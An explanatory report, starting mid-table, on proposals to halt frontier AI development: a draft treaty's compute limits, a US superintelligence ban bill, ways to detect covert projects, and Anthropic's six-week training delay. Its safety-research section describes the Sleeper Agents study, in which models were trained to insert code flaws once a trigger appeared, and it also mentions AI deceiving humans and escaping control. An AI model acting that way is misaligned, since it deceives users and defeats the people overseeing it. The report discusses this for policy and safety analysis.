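| Larger cluster | Registered within 120 days and moved to a declared, monitored building |

The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU AI Act's strictest duties begin. DeepSeek's V3 model used about three times that limit. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to reach it. Governments would update their registers of large clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

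A limit on compute becomes less effective as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability about sevenfold. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes compliance harder to verify. An example of the second kind is research on training a model across many small, scattered clusters.

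People could keep using existing models. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. The authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think this ban would fail without them. They also concede that the treaty would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that authoritarian governments could abuse.

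### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

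The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so a system that only equalled people would count. The definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release attributed two of these traits to current models. The libertarian magazine, which opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw systems the leading companies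 already have. It adds that the bill forbids developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

A ban on possession could reach well beyond those companies. A student who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait would have to delete it or risk prosecution. The maximum sentence is 20 years, though a prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness. Uncertainty about which models have the listed traits could deter many people from using lawful ones.

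It is much less clear that the bill would bind the government. Sanders and Casar apply the ban to any "person or entity" and do not mention federal agencies or classified work in their summary. American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" may be broader, but unless Congress names federal agencies, a defence laboratory could argue that the ban does not apply to it.

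Private contractors would have a weaker case, because they are plainly persons. The Pentagon relies on companies for its most capable models, so the ban could restrict military AI indirectly. The sponsors say the ban's prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An exemption might look like the one in American nuclear weapons law, which forbids private people to make the weapons but authorises the government to do so.

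The sponsors want the United States to seek a worldwide ban, but the domestic pause would take effect without one. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Some people the bill would restrain support it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but gives the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to AI that designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

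### What a ban would do to the race

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, studied how to police its research rules in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He expects that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

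The example from the start of the report shows why such a deep cut is risky. Without a rule, cooperative researchers produced 100 units of progress a year and the covert programme produced 20, of which 14 came from open research. Suppose a ban cuts cooperative output to 5 units and nobody finds the covert programme. The programme then gets 0.7 units from open research and adds 6 of its own, for a total of 6.7, which is more than the cooperative researchers produce.

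At that rate the covert programme needs about 30 years, instead of 10, to reach the dangerous capability of 200 units. But the cooperative side now needs 40 years, so the ban also puts the covert programme in the lead. Supporters of a ban can argue that inspectors might find the project in the 20 extra years, or that scientists might learn to make such systems safe. Opponents can reply that if neither happens, the covert programme will reach the dangerous capability first.

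### Where inspectors would look

Scher lists 28 ways to gain confidence that nobody is breaking a research ban. Eight concern covert projects, and twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, such as former AI developers that still run existing models. Five monitor how registered chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. These options are at very different stages of development. Governments already know how to interview scientists and reward informants, but software that proves what a chip has computed still needs a good deal of research.

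Chips are the most obvious physical trace of a secret project. Governments could combine manufacturers' sales records with customs data and reports from owners to look for missing chips. Smuggling weakens this method, because about 160 H100 equivalents without records would be enough to exceed the draft's training limit within six months.

Electricity use reveals only large projects. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, about as much as a small town uses. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment, although a state could hide them on an industrial site that already uses a lot of power. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, which a single public car charger can supply.

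Much of the research happens at that smaller scale. Scher cites a 2025 study in which his colleague Peter Barnett examined the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than 8 H100 equivalents. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A search for hardware could therefore detect a large training run but miss many of the experiments that made it possible.

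To build a leading model, a covert laboratory would eventually need to test its best ideas on more than eight chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If it used a registered data centre, inspectors could compare its training code with known methods and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. Scher considers this check especially valuable, but it cannot help if the laboratory has a large secret data centre of its own. He regards such data centres as the hardest problem in verification.

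Intelligence agencies could also track money and people, looking for unexplained chip rentals or for specialists who left their jobs and stopped answering messages. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters to frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

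Silence in the journals alerted Georgy Flerov to the American bomb project. A ban on AI research would remove this clue, because nearly everyone would stop publishing and silence would no longer distinguish a secret project from researchers who had obeyed the ban.

Inspections would be needed to confirm suspicions of a secret project. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. Under Article III of the draft agreement, a council must approve such inspections. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also relies on each country's intelligence services to watch the other country.

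### How long a secret might last

Scher expects informants and conventional espionage to be the best means of finding a covert project. If each of *n* employees independently has a chance *q* of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With 1,000 employees and *q* at 0.1%, that chance is about 63%, and over five years it exceeds 99%.

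The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests a far lower figure. Biopreparat, its civilian cover organisation, had about 30,000 staff in the 1980s, by common estimates. It was founded in 1973, and the first senior insider to tell the West about it was Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989. That is one disclosure in about 480,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 employees would have a 0.2% chance of exposure in a year.

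But few of Biopreparat's staff officially knew its purpose. At one institute, 30 of 4,200 had clearance. If that share held throughout the organisation, which is a guess, about 214 people were fully informed. One disclosure among them in sixteen years implies a 25% yearly chance of a disclosure from a project with 1,000 fully informed employees.

The American atomic bomb project leaked faster. At least four people at the Los Alamos laboratory (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer) passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The table uses a rough average of 3,000 staff over two and a half years.

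| Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance that one person talks | Exposure of a 1,000-person project within a year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative assumption | 0.1% | 63% | 99% |
| Los Alamos | 0.05% | 41% | 93% |
| Biopreparat, fully informed staff only | 0.03% | 25% | 77% |
| Biopreparat, all staff | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 1% |

These figures could easily be wrong, because a single defection is very little evidence. Statistical uncertainty alone would allow anything from 0.005% to 1.2% for the yearly estimate in the last row. Biopreparat also grew over time, so using its later staff numbers for the whole period makes the rate look too low.

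The most doubtful assumption is that employees decide independently whether to talk, because colleagues have the same guards, loyalties and fears. Suppose that half of all projects are so tightly controlled that nobody would talk, while in the other half each employee has a 0.2% chance of talking each year. The average chance per employee is still 0.1%, but the chance that a project is exposed within a year falls from 63% to 43%.

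A disclosure also may not reach the public or prove that a secret project exists. The Los Alamos spies informed only a rival government. Pasechnik defected with a detailed insider's account of the biological weapons programme, but Russia did not admit to the programme until more than two years later. A government that received a similar report about AI would still have to decide whether to believe it and whether acting on it would expose the informant.

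Rewards could make disclosure more likely. Scher suggests adapting the American programme for informants on financial crime, which pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also proposes asylum for informants and their families. Asylum matters most for informants in closed states, who may have no journalist to call and no safe way to leave. If secrets leak faster from open societies, violations would come to light sooner there, which gives some support to Steven Koonin's objection that closed states can treat compliance as optional.

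### Better methods and automated researchers

The rules would also weaken over time, because training a model of a given ability would take less and less computation. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, can perform about 10^23 FLOP in six months, a thousandth of what a 10^26 FLOP model takes to train today. If the computation needed fell threefold a year, the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, the cluster could train an equally able model after a little over six years. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, it could do so in less than two.

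A research ban could delay this considerably. If progress in methods fell in proportion to research effort, a cut to 10% would stretch the six years to about 63 and the two years to about 17. This is the best argument for restricting research as well as chips. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the remaining researchers are no more productive than before and that AI does not replace the ones who left.

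AI is already doing some of the researchers' work. According to Reason, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

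Replacing researchers with AI would weaken every detection method that depends on people. Suppose a covert project replaced 900 of its 1,000 employees with AI. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% per employee per year, its yearly chance of exposure would fall from 63% to about 10%. There would also be fewer specialists to recruit, to interview, or to notice missing from conferences. Scher observes that a secret project now needs both experts and compute, but that an AI able to do the research would leave compute as the only essential input. But if an AI did the research on a registered chip, inspectors could read everything it wrote without violating a person's privacy.

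Training such an AI would be hard to undo. Barnett notes that the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that a state could not prove it had deleted every copy. Running a model takes only a few chips, so inspectors would have to start looking for small clusters once a dangerous model existed. He concludes that before such a model exists, governments should act to preserve their ability to impose limits, for instance by keeping track of chips, even if they are not yet convinced they will need a ban. He argues against waiting because he considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses verification can later change its mind.

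### Why states refuse inspection

Arms control is rare even for weapons that are much easier to count. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. A state will accept limits only if it can verify that its rival is complying, but the inspections this requires may also reveal where the rival's forces are and how to destroy them. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even though both would save money by arming less.

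If a secret AI project is equally likely to be at any of ten military bases, a rival that wants an 80% chance of finding it must inspect eight. But the host may think that opening more than three would expose its defences, in which case no number of inspections satisfies both sides. The host may therefore refuse even if it has no secret project.

Coe and Vaynman found this conflict in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iran's recent complaints about inspectors also fit their theory. The theory explains why spy satellites helped arms control. The satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos without sending anyone inside.

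In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, examine how two features of dual-use technology affect the problem. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and the other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreements are hardest to reach when both are true.

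AI seems to have both features. A data centre that serves a bank can also train a targeting system, and armies are adding AI to logistics, intelligence and weapons. Barnett expects some states to refuse access to military data centres and classified research programmes. He points out that refusal is a problem even if these states are hiding nothing, because their rivals cannot know that.

Technology might reduce the conflict. A tamper-resistant device on a chip could report that the chip was running an existing model rather than training a new one, without revealing what the model was for. Barnett also describes a crude fallback in which states disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The inspectors would learn almost nothing about past work, but the owners would lose the use of their chips. Neither method helps with chips whose location is secret.

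### Whether a state would build what might destroy it

Some supporters of a ban think the temptation to cheat is weaker than it looks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, a rival might attack to stop it from being built. A government in a hurry might also lose control of the system, and one that kept control could use it to end democracy at home. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will.

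This works only if leaders think the risk of losing control is high enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each state, and racing alone was worth 4. If a state racing alone has a probability *p* of losing control, and that outcome is worth −10, its expected payoff is 4 − 14*p*, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above about 7%. A leader who believes the risk is 10% should prefer mutual restraint, while one who believes it is 2% should cheat.

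The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe, and there is little sign that they share the researchers' fears. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees AI as a prize. The draft concedes that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but predicts that this will change once leaders understand the danger.

Sceptics can also point to the Soviet Union, which produced smallpox as a weapon although an epidemic could have spread back to its own people. Its officials evidently thought they could manage the danger or would never have to use the weapon. A covert AI programme also need not aim at superintelligence. A government might want a system just good enough to break into foreign networks or design weapons, and nobody knows how to tell in advance how close such a system would come to escaping control.

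Still, more employees of a secret project might be willing to expose it if they shared the fear that it might kill their families. The KGB's briefings, by contrast, had led Biopreparat's scientists to believe that their work protected the country.

### What safety research would lose

A ban would also restrict some of the people trying to make AI safe, because the line between safety and capability is often unclear. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. A rule against making general-purpose models more capable might have forbidden that work.

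The American bill could cause a more direct problem by outlawing some safety research. Safety researchers sometimes build a misbehaving model on purpose. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to act helpfully until they saw a trigger and then to insert flaws into computer code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Such a model deceives people by design, so it would appear to have one of the forbidden traits, and a researcher who kept it could be breaking the law. An exemption for licensed safety laboratories might solve this, but it would create another group of permitted projects that people could use to hide forbidden work.

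The draft agreement is more permissive. Scientists could study existing models and train them further within the limits, and the coalition could approve larger runs for safety evaluations. But scientists could not test their methods on newer models, which may fail in ways that older ones do not. Some developers hope that future AI will do most of the safety research. The draft questions this, because an AI capable of solving the problem may not be trustworthy, and a weaker one that people could trust may not be able to solve it.

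If open safety research shrank, covert programmes could also suffer. They would have fewer published safety methods to copy and no outside experts to find their mistakes. The draft treaty's exceptions for safety work would therefore benefit even people who broke it.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

The most recent restraint by an AI company was voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

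The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. A small effect is plausible because other companies can keep training and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, which may benefit the run when it starts.

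Although the forecast is modelled rather than measured, it supports the asymmetry argument for one company acting alone. A compulsory halt for every developer would work differently, because competitors could not fill the gap and research on better methods would stop too. The forecast also leaves out the security benefit the delay is meant to bring. If six weeks of security work prevented a spy from copying Anthropic's next model, it could delay a covert programme by far more than three days.
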